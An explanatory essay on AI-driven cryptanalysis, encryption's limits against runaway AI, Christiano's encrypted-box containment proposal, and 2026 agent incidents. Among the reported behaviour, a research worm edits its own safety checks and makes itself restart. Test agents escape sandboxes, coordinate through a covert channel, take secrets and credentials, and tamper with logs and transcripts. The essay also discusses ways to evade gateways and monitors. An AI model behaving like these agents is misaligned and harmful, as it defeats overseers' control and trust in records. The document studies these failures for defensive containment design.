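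Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK would then lose the efficiency that was its main attraction. According to Cryptography Engineering, the most worrying part is that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The tools already existed, and the model applied them more thoroughly than anyone had before. Many lesser-known schemes may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had the time to look for.

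The other attack was on a weakened AES with 7 rounds instead of 10. Such attacks store intermediate results in a huge table and look values up in it. In earlier versions, one stage had to try 256 possibilities for an unknown value. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster overall.

Even so, the attack takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker first has to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At 10¹⁸ messages a second, the encryption alone would take 1.3 million years. The attack does not break the full cipher. At first the model wouldn't attempt the problem, on the grounds that nothing easy was left to find, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to try. Two people then spent nearly a month checking the result.

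Attacks that run to completion are easier to check, and one of them shows how quickly a cipher's safety margin can shrink. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer, although its researchers had not finished studying it. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests in which models look for mathematical attacks on historical algorithms. Outsiders can use it to track this kind of progress.

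In November 2026 Anthropic released results on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves very large versions of these problems far faster than any algorithm known before. A group of independent cryptographers examined the algorithm, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that it doesn't threaten the standards as people use them.

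A new attack can be far faster than an old one on very large problems and still be harmless at the sizes that encryption uses. Let n measure the size of the lattice's building blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ n)². At n = 256, the size that ML-KEM uses, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹²⁸⁰, so the new one is far slower. It becomes faster only when n is above about 6,000. At n = 1,048,576, the exponents are 524,288 for the old attack and 8,000 for the new. CIRG estimates that the real attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard versions.

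Improvements could move the crossing point, and CIRG expects some in the near future. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that both standards use, but raise its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

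OpenAI's claim in October that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is another example of the gap between theory and practice. This conjecture, which underlies many proofs that problems are hard to solve, holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported at the time that software had checked the proof but no independent expert had. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, does not judge the proof, but calculates that its algorithm just tries every possibility on puzzles with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle larger than that. The hypothesis may therefore be false without any real problem becoming easier to solve.

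AI review can also strengthen trust in a scheme. For more than 25 years, people had suspected that the US National Security Agency (NSA) chose starting values for certain elliptic curves that gave them hidden weaknesses. TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence* reports that an internal Claude model traced the origin of five of these values in under half an hour and found nothing wrong. Metz mentions a Google team that used AI to prove the security of Signal's protocol.

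A recent NSA warning fits this picture less well. On 2 December 2026 the agency urged faster adoption of post-quantum methods. According to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026), it said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use. Eight companies backed the call the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The lattice results don't match that description well, since they weaken nothing at the sizes in use and concern the methods the agency wants people to adopt. The warning may rest on something unpublished. There were rumours in late November that Anthropic had broken 2048-bit RSA, but Metz reports that nobody has done so.

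A defender can't count on learning in time that an algorithm has been broken. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies have usually kept such discoveries secret, and a runaway system would have the same reason to hide them. The article also cites a NIST estimate that bringing a new algorithm into general use takes 10 to 20 years, whereas the attack on HAWK took 60 hours to find.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also recommends building systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. If a key exchange combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, an intruder has to break both, just as they would have to get through two gateways from different makers placed one behind the other.

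### Errors in the code

All of these attacks target the mathematics of encryption. Most intruders instead get past encryption by exploiting a programmer's mistake, and AI that can find such mistakes is already a practical threat. Anthropic reports that the same model found exploitable errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data.

If a program that is supposed to generate random 128-bit keys starts its random-number generator from one of only 2³² possible values, an intruder who knows about the error has to try at most 4.3 billion keys, which takes 72 minutes at a million a second. The keys still look random, and the cipher itself is no weaker.

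An error in code affects one library, and a patch fixes it, often within days, on every machine that installs it. A break in the mathematics affects every program that uses the scheme, however carefully written, and a patch helps only if it replaces the scheme. Even then, the new scheme doesn't protect encrypted data that eavesdroppers have already stored.

An intruder is more likely to get in through code errors, though. The ordinary defences are using few libraries, testing them with the best available models before an intruder does, and installing patches promptly. Formal verification can also help, but cryptographic code that always gives correct answers can still leak a key through the time it takes to run.

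### What encryption leaves exposed

In 2010, Schneier argued that cryptography was badly suited to the main problems of network security, including worms, break-ins and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic. His reason, which still holds, was that encryption protects data while it is stored or moving, but most attacks happen where somebody is using it.

The hospital's records server has to decrypt a record before it can display or search it. A program that controls the server then can read the record in memory, along with the key used to decrypt it. (Some methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but they are too slow for most of the hospital's work.) If the server holds the keys to all the records, encrypting the disk protects them from someone who steals the disk but does almost nothing to stop an intruder who controls the server.

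Encryption also can't detect misuse by someone with valid access. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 attacks on AI agents, most of them on commercial products, and stress that the attackers needed no sophisticated technical tools. In several cases, an agent that could legitimately read private data sent it to an outsider. A hostile scheduling agent would still pass every identity check, as it would with zero-trust networking.

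An observer who cannot read an encrypted connection can still see who is communicating, when, and how much. If the cancer clinic's server contacts the taxi service shortly after a patient arrives, the observer can guess the diagnosis. The hospital could hide the pattern by sending a message of fixed size every ten seconds, even when it has nothing to communicate. An agent that makes 500 requests a day would then send 8,640 messages, about 17 times the traffic. That is practical for short questions but not for X-ray images.

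Finally, a program can delete files it can't read. It can also encrypt the hospital's already encrypted files again with its own key, as criminals do when they demand a ransom. Encrypting every file beforehand would not have saved Maersk's data from NotPetya. Only an offline copy, which is a form of separation, helps against such attacks.

### Keys that no single machine controls

An intruder who captures a computer also gets the keys stored on it, so it makes sense to keep important keys elsewhere. A hardware key store is a small, separate device that generates a key, never releases it, and does the signing or decrypting itself. A phone's SIM card is a familiar example, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's key-safe is an extreme one.

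Suppose the radiology desk's signing key is in such a device and a hostile program takes over the desk's computer. The program can still use the device to sign commands, because the device can't detect the takeover, but the program can't copy the key out of it. Once staff disconnect the computer, the forgeries stop, and nobody has to replace keys in every scanner. The hospital can limit the damage before then by setting the device to sign at most 60 commands a day, or to sign only when someone presses a button after reading the command on the device's own screen. The computer's screen wouldn't be reliable for this, because the program could display one command and submit another.

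For rare and dangerous actions, such as changing a scanner's software or opening a new gateway, the hospital can require several people to agree. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five people each hold a share of a key, and any three of them together can use it. In the usual method, the key is the height of a parabola at x = 0, and each share is a different point on the curve. It takes three points to determine the parabola and recover the key.

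In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17, and the secret is 6. The administrator picks the other two coefficients at random, say 3 and 5, and computes

f(x) = 6 + 3x + 5x²

for x = 1 to 5, which gives the shares 14, 15, 9, 13 and 10. The first three holders can recover the secret from

f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 42 − 45 + 9 = 6.

Two holders together learn nothing about the secret, because for each of the 17 possible secrets exactly one such curve passes through their two points. Neither more computing power nor a breakthrough in mathematics would change this. A real scheme uses a prime large enough for a 128-bit or 256-bit secret.

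If an intruder has an independent 10% chance of capturing each holder, it has a 0.86% chance of capturing at least three of the five, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The scheme also tolerates absences. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, the hospital would fail to reach three holders only 0.86% of the time. Requiring all five would cut the intruder's chance to 0.001%, but the hospital would be unable to act 41% of the time, which could be disastrous in an emergency.

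These figures apply only if the holders are independent. If five people approve requests on the same model of phone, one flaw may compromise all five phones. Five AI agents built on the same model may all accept the same deceptive request. AI Frontiers proposes a 3-of-5 arrangement for distributing keys between strangers if public-key encryption fails. The five providers would be in different countries so that no single government could force enough of them to cooperate. Hospitals could similarly choose holders from different departments who use different equipment.

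In the basic method, three people have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine gets the key. The hospital can avoid this for commands and updates by giving each of the five people an ordinary signing key and having the scanner check for at least three valid signatures, so that no machine ever holds enough keys to act alone.

### Encryption as cover for the intruder

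The same ciphers would protect a runaway system just as well. If it encrypts its traffic, a gateway can't read the instructions that its copies exchange. If it encrypts a dormant copy of itself on a disk, investigators find only a file of random-looking bytes. Nearly all legitimate traffic is now encrypted too, so the intruder's messages don't stand out. This is a serious objection to the claim that more encryption means more control, because defenders who can't inspect their own network may not notice that the system is spreading until it has spread widely.

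The usual reply is that defenders should inspect data at the ends of a connection, where their own machines decrypt it. The hospital can also make the gateway an endpoint. The scheduling agent then encrypts its question for the gateway, which decrypts it, checks it, and encrypts it again for the records server. The gateway drops anything it can't decrypt. Inside a compartment, zero-trust identity checks force an intruder's private channel to use a captured machine's identity, so investigators at least know where to look.

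Traffic patterns can expose an intruder, just as they expose the hospital's patients. Encryption barely changes the size of a file, so a gateway that only counts bytes can still detect a 16-gigabyte model being sent out. An intruder could avoid notice by sending 200 megabytes a day for 80 days, unless the compartment normally sends so little that even this is conspicuous.

Inspection also has drawbacks. If a gateway decrypts all traffic, one break-in there exposes all of it. Software that inspects data on an endpoint is useless once the intruder controls that endpoint, unless it runs somewhere the intruder can't alter it, such as in the hypervisor beneath a virtual machine. Inspection also doesn't work outside the defenders' own networks, where the intruder may control both ends of a connection.

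Governments could try to read such traffic by demanding master keys to everyone's encryption. The United States proposed a similar scheme in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would hold and use under court order, but it was never widely adopted. Master keys would probably backfire as a defence against a runaway AI, because the AI could use a cipher that has no master key, and the stored keys would be an extremely valuable target.

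An encrypted copy of a program on a disk has to be decrypted before an ordinary computer can run it. While it is running, the program and its key are both in memory, where the computer's owner can in principle find them.

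## Could a dangerous program be run entirely in encrypted form?

An ordinary computer has to decrypt a program before running it. Fully homomorphic encryption removes this requirement by letting a machine compute on encrypted data without the key. The result is also encrypted, so the machine's operator can't read it. The technique is usually meant to let people send private data to a cloud service, but a few writers on AI risk have proposed using it to run programs that would be too dangerous to run unencrypted.

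### Adding numbers without seeing them

Suppose the hospital wants an outside company to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. The hospital's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key:

3 + 20 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,068

4 + 10 + 8 × 1,009 = 8,086

The company adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 13,154. The hospital divides this by 1,009, which leaves a remainder of 37, and reads the last digit, 7, the sum of 3 and 4. The company can also multiply the encrypted numbers, which gives 40,979,848. Dividing that by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 322, and its last digit, 2, matches the last digit of 3 × 4 = 12.

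Anyone could find a key this small. With much larger numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to recover the key, because the random multiples of 10, called noise, keep the encrypted numbers from being exact multiples of it. But the noise grows with each operation. If the company multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 once more, the remainder should be 322 × 23 = 7,406. That is larger than the key, so the hospital gets a remainder of 343 instead and reads the last digit as 3 when it should be 6.

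Craig Gentry solved this problem in 2009. In his method, the hospital also gives the company an encrypted copy of the key. When the noise gets too large, the company encrypts the number a second time and uses the encrypted key to remove the inner layer. This clears the old noise and adds a smaller, fixed amount of new noise. The outer layer stays on, so the company never sees the number. The company can repeat this step as often as it needs to, but each repetition takes a lot of computation. *FESC* (2026), a design for running AI models on encrypted text, avoids the step by limiting in advance how many multiplications can be done in a row.

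Addition and multiplication are enough for any computation. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" is x × y, and "not x" is 1 − x. Engineers can build every digital circuit from "and" and "not". A program is also data for an interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions, so the hospital can encrypt the program as well as its input.

A computer working on encrypted data can't skip calculations whose results aren't needed, because skipping them would reveal something about the data to the operator. To find one name among a million encrypted records, it has to process every record.

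### Christiano's box

Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed running an untrusted AI in encrypted form to get useful work out of it. Christiano, who then described himself as a cryptographer and not an AI researcher, wanted the AI to take on an ambitious task, designing a second AI that was provably safe.

1. The researchers write a checker, a program that decides automatically whether a proposed output is acceptable.
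2. They encrypt the AI and all the information it needs, and keep the secret key well away from the machine that will run it.
3. The machine runs the AI for a fixed time. The AI's one proposed output is encrypted.
4. The researchers delete the AI.
5. The machine runs the checker on the encrypted output. The researchers decrypt only the verdict, a single bit.
6. If the verdict is no, they decrypt nothing else. If it is yes, they decrypt the output. (In the original task, where the output is itself an AI, they run it encrypted and decrypt only what it produces.)

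The machine's operator learns at most the program's length and running time, and padding can disguise both. The program can read whatever the researchers put in its input, but it can't find out anything about the machine or its surroundings.

Christiano's central claim is that the running program has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". If it could make the processor give off a distinctive pattern of heat or radio waves, an observer could use that pattern to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which the cipher is meant to make impossible. The argument covers every covert channel out of that machine, including those nobody has thought of, whereas seL4's proofs leave out timing. When a reader suggested that the AI might signal in Morse code by pausing, Christiano replied that an encrypted program cannot pause, because the machine performs the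 same operations whatever the program is computing. The machine that holds the key lacks this protection and could still leak information.

### Objections to the box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected to the checker because he thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions as an AI modified itself, and could not certify a finished AI built by an enemy. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that the AI could be made to supply the proof. But he conceded that even formally defining "safe" might be as hard as the original problem.

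Yudkowsky's objection seems decisive against the original task, but it doesn't apply to narrower ones, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. To check an answer, a program only has to multiply the factors together and confirm that each is prime.

Factoring also avoids a second difficulty, which is that the AI can influence people through its decrypted output. A number has only one set of prime factors, so the AI can only give the right answer or fail. If the hospital asked for an operating-theatre timetable and a thousand timetables would pass the checker, the AI could convey about ten bits of information by choosing among them. Even a refusal has an effect, since it might lead the researchers to try a similar AI with more computing power.

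Readers also worried that the AI would corrupt the checker. Christiano replied that the checker can be simple enough for people to prove how it behaves on any input of the agreed length. One reader proposed using several checkers, since two with independent 50% chances of a flaw would have only a 25% chance of both being flawed. Another doubted that anyone could know the flaws were independent, a problem that also arises with gateways from different makers.

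Somebody also has to hold the key, and that person may decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity. Christiano agreed that this was a problem. He hoped researchers could destroy the original key and keep a restricted one that opens only approved outputs, but he had no worked-out design. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a forum essay that its author later revised, raises the larger worry that whoever holds the key to a contained superintelligence decides whether and when to release it. The essay suggests dividing the key among countries or institutions, as in the 3-of-5 scheme. That prevents one holder from acting alone, but several could still agree to do something reckless.

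The cipher itself might also fail. Christiano argued that its designers have to solve a mathematical problem, not outwit the AI: "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right." He added that if it did fail, the researchers would have lost only a little time. That is true only if they would have run the AI anyway. If they ran it because they trusted the encryption, they could lose a great deal.

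There is more reason to worry about the cipher now than in 2010. Fully homomorphic encryption generally depends on structured lattices, which Anthropic's November 2026 algorithm attacks. The algorithm doesn't threaten ML-KEM, whose building blocks have size 256. But its advantage grows with size, and *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses blocks of size 65,536. Cryptographers have also broken the default settings of a widely used software library by exploiting rare decryption errors. Such attacks rely on seeing some decrypted results, which is another reason to decrypt as little as possible.

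### The search for perfect secrecy

Lysandre Terrisse wanted to avoid relying on unproven mathematics. The first plan used a quantum version of homomorphic encryption, devised by Min Liang, that was supposed to be as secret as a one-time pad and to slow programs by a factor of three at most. The scheme needed a quantum computer far more capable than any that exists. It was also flawed, as Terrisse (2026) recounts in *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. One of its basic operations flips a target bit only if a control bit is 1, so an observer who saw that the encrypted data hadn't changed could conclude that the control bit was 0.

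Terrisse now proposes secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers developed in the 1980s and which runs on ordinary computers. The program's owner splits each of its bits into three random-looking shares and sends one share to each of three computers. The computers add secrets by adding their shares, and multiply them by exchanging more random-looking messages. No single computer holds any information about the program, so an observer who saw only one of them would learn nothing, even with unlimited computing power. The third computer is necessary because two alone can't carry out the "and" operation secretly.

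This method relies on a physical assumption instead of a mathematical one. Any two of the computers could recover the program by pooling their shares, so Terrisse recommends shielding them and keeping them at least a kilometre apart. Distance slows the work because each layer of multiplications has to wait for messages. A million successive layers would add about three seconds at one kilometre, but about 14 hours if the computers were on opposite sides of the Earth. In Terrisse's demonstration, the method made a simple grid simulation three times slower, but all the shares were on one machine. That figure therefore includes no network delay and is a poor guide to the slowdown for large AI models.

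Perfect secrecy doesn't make the output any safer. When Terrisse presented the quantum plan, a reader wondered whether 65,536 bits might be too few for the AI to persuade somebody to release it. Terrisse replied that this is 8,192 characters of text, which seemed more than enough, and thought even 256 bits, or 32 characters, would be too many if people studied them closely. Terrisse would not approve of building a superintelligence even with no output at all, and saw the box as a precaution in case somebody ran one anyway.

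There may be no safe amount of information to let the program leak. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information leaks doesn't limit the harm when the sender can choose what to leak. If the sender and an outside accomplice both know which yes-or-no question has the most damaging answer, they can agree on it without communicating, and one bit can convey the answer. The safest outputs, whatever their length, are therefore those where the checker leaves the program no choice about what to send.

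### How slow is it?

In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program might run a couple of billion times slower than an ordinary one, though he hoped researchers could eventually reduce the slowdown to about a hundred times. *FHE Can't Save Us* puts the slowdown at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

Neural networks are relatively well suited to running in encrypted form, because they consist mostly of additions and multiplications in a fixed order. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents Themis, which ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on 128 tokens of encrypted text, using one Nvidia H100 processor. An earlier system, THOR, needed 1,651.9 seconds for the same task. Themis was 4.51 times faster, so it took about 366 seconds.

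Judging by its speed and memory, the same processor would need roughly a hundredth of a second without encryption, so encryption makes the calculation nearly 40,000 times slower. Each pass produces one new token. If every token took a full pass, a 1,000-token answer would take about four days, and a model a hundred times larger would need over a year on the same hardware. Systems such as *Cachemir* shorten this by reusing work from earlier tokens, and *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the calculation over several processors. But many large models normally reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. Encryption hides which ones are needed, so the machine would have to use them all.

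Christiano's box would be slower still, because these systems solve an easier problem. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a set-up in which the server can read the model's parameters and only the user's text is encrypted. In Christiano's box, the model itself may be dangerous, so its parameters have to be encrypted too. With the settings that *Cachemir* uses, a full-size encrypted block takes up about 29 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers, or nearly 900 bytes each. At that rate, eight billion parameters would fill about 7 terabytes instead of 16 gigabytes, although engineers could probably reduce this.

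*FHE Can't Save Us* says that, on very optimistic assumptions, special chips could reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but it questions whether they would arrive in time and whether AI companies would pay even ten times as much. With a 100-fold slowdown, the 366-second pass would take about a second, fast enough for many questions. Christiano has since commented that he still thinks the cryptography is sound but no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting.

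### Locking the program in

Christiano's method runs the suspect program itself in encrypted form, and people outside hold the key, whereas ordinary encryption protects the hospital's records and commands from the program. With Christiano's method, the hospital wouldn't have to protect every asset separately, but it would have to identify the dangerous program before running it, because the method can't contain a program that is already running freely on the network.

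Homomorphic encryption could even help a runaway AI hide. If the AI ran its copies under this encryption, the owners of the machines it had taken over could not read them, even while they were running. At present the slowdown makes this a poor way to hide, but Terrisse worried that a much faster method would let people train dangerous AI on rented computers without anyone noticing.

The box is also unsuitable for AI agents, which are useful because they act on the world. Each booking the hospital's scheduling agent makes has to be decrypted before it takes effect, and each patient's reply has to be encrypted and passed back in. At 366 seconds per token, a booking that required 2,000 tokens would take more than eight days.

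Even if encrypted computation added no overhead, the agent could still leak information through its choice of slots. The checker would also have to decide automatically whether each action was harmless, and no simple program can reliably judge free text, such as a message to a patient. An agent with enough freedom to be useful would therefore have much the same influence on the world as one running unencrypted behind the same gateway.

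## What have experiments and incidents with AI agents shown?

An AI agent must run unencrypted to do useful work, so containing it depends on the network around it. In 2026, experiments by researchers and accidents at several AI companies showed how far agents could spread through networks.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to plan each attack. Earlier worms such as NotPetya carried a fixed set of attacks. This one examines each machine it finds, identifies its likely weaknesses, writes an attack to exploit them, and copies itself over if the attack works. The model is an ordinary one from 2025 that anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor, so no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account.

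The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines set up to resemble a company's network, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The researchers gave every machine at least one flaw from public lists of the bugs, weak passwords and careless settings that intruders commonly exploit. They ran the experiment 15 times, releasing a single copy in each run and leaving it alone for seven days.

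| Stage | Machines, on average | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| The worm took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| A new copy of the worm was running | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 70% of the network. The paper's figure for this share, 73.8%, is the 23.1 machines exploited divided by only the 31.3 whose flaws the worm had found.

Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the model's code. The copies made up for this by trying again. Three independent attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.56³), but the actual attempts can't have been fully independent, because some machines were never taken over during the week.

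Installing security patches quickly would have helped less than usual. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers gave the worm access to the published descriptions of these flaws, and it took control of a machine in 41 of 67 attempts.

Guan and colleagues used a flat network, in which every machine could contact every other, and installed nothing to detect or resist the worm. They describe this as the worst case. The experiment therefore measures how a worm spreads inside one compartment, not how well gateways work. It suggests that the example of a hundred compartments was pessimistic in assuming that a program soon controls every compartment it enters, because this worm needed about five days to reach half the machines, even though all of them had flaws.

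In these runs, disconnecting the first infected machine would have left every copy of the worm without a model, although the researchers write that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have a processor that could run the model, and copies on the others had to send their questions back through the copies that had created them. In practice, to save equipment, the researchers ran the model for all 15 experiments on a shared pool of processors, and every question reached it through the first infected machine.

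In a separate test, the researchers attached real processors and gave the worm administrator access. It set up its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts, so the claim is plausible for a network with several such machines. Even on that kind of network, a gateway that kept cameras and office computers from contacting the machines with large processors would leave most copies of the worm unable to plan.

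One run that the researchers excluded from their results shows how much shared passwords matter. They had accidentally included a file of administrator passwords for the whole network with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, passed them to its other copies and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy except one they had missed, which used the same passwords to start a second wave.

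### Keeping the worm in the laboratory

The worm sometimes altered its own code when that code blocked it. The researchers had included a list of machines not to attack and a check that the worm was running inside a virtual machine. In several runs, copies edited one or the other. In two runs, copies also arranged to restart if stopped, although nobody had told them to.

Guan and colleagues had planned for this. Their rule is that "containment enforcement must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". Anything inside a virtual machine is within the worm's power once it controls that machine, so they put the barriers in the physical servers underneath:

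1. A default-deny filter controls all traffic leaving the virtual machines.
2. A stand-in for the internet supplies software that the researchers had stored beforehand and can't fetch anything new.
3. The servers themselves can't contact the internet.
4. The worm has to obtain a permit from a service on the server before it starts.

The permit only protects against a researcher starting the worm on the wrong computer, because anyone who stole the code could delete the permit requirement. Other programs on the servers continually check that the barriers are in place, and one restores a critical network setting within a minute if it disappears.

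The researchers saw no breach. When they reviewed the set-up afterwards, they found one small gap through which the worm could have sent messages to a few services on the server, but not received replies. This was not a very strong test of the barriers, however, because the worm attacked applications and operating systems and showed no ability to attack the hypervisor, on which all four layers depend.

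### A simulated company with four segments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much stronger models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four segments, and the attack takes 32 steps, from a first foothold to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate simulation. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's result in an earlier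 test as 2 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the full corporate simulation.

Models that anyone can download are about seven months behind on this test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that one of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at an estimated cost of $46 per attempt.

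AISI's test provides little evidence about how well dividing a network works, because the designers arranged the flaws so that a route through all four segments exists. The results show that a model can often find and follow such a route, but a well-built network may not contain one. The test network also had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

Small obstacles can make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 3 times in 10 would have to succeed at 96.3% of steps, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.3. At 98.4% per step, it would finish 6 times in 10. If defenders could reduce its success to 90% per step, it would finish only 3% of the time. A real intruder can repeat a failed step, but each repetition gives the defenders another chance to notice.

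So far, AI agents have been fairly easy to notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested them on company-like networks with some defences on the machines. The agents got past some of these defences, but they were unreliable in long attacks and triggered warnings. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a similar judgement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which in March 2026, shortly before the April results, called current models' attacks noisy. More recently, the evaluator Irregular reported its own tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average score for simulated network attacks rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, while the score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

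### The Hugging Face intrusion

An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. In the Hugging Face case, the first alarm came two weeks before the break-in.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent under test was meant to run in its own sandbox without free access to the internet and get software only through a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

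The agents had also used the package service to leave one another messages, which made it a covert channel. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying this for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Since every sandbox could write to the same service, the 1,200 sandboxes were effectively one compartment.

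OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents moving through the network by way of the package service, but decided that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the package service had failed under the agents' activity, staff took it offline. They removed the login that the agents had shared and blocked the known flaws.
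- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Within a day the agents had found a new way to leave messages, and they soon reached the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about.

OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had been trained while the first message board existed. So repairing the service may have closed the channel without changing the model's tendency to look for such channels. The company began containing the agents on 20 July, more than three weeks after the alarm in June.

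By then the agents had also spread inside OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems. Another model then found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login. The agents did not need to break encryption because they could access the keys.

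The records of what happened were not fully reliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs. Guan and colleagues expected this problem with their worm, so they confirmed each infection by inspecting the machines directly.

### Missing boundaries and broken ones

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The misconfiguration suggests that a barrier was missing rather than defeated.

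The Hugging Face case involved both kinds of failure.

| Boundary | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Between one test sandbox and another | Missing in practice, because all the sandboxes shared a package service |
| Between a sandbox and the virtual machine around it | Overcome |
| Between OpenAI's test network and the internet | Overcome |
| Around some Hugging Face users' accounts | Missing, because the users' credentials were public |
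| Around Hugging Face's production servers | Overcome |
| Around a customer's sandboxes at Modal, a cloud company | Missing, because the customer required no login |
| Between Modal's customers | Held, according to Modal |

The two Modal entries come from a statement by Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Bubna has an interest in saying that Modal's own isolation held, but his account is consistent with OpenAI's.

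Missing boundaries are easier to fix because people can find them by looking. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

If an agent can overcome a boundary, the boundary needs a different design. OpenAI relied on a service connected both to the agents and to the outside, and a flaw in that service gave the agents a way out. The equivalent service in Guan and colleagues' laboratory held only stored copies of software, and it ran on a server with no route to the internet. An agent that took over that service would still have had to get past another barrier. This design is less convenient for the agents, because they can't install anything the researchers didn't anticipate.

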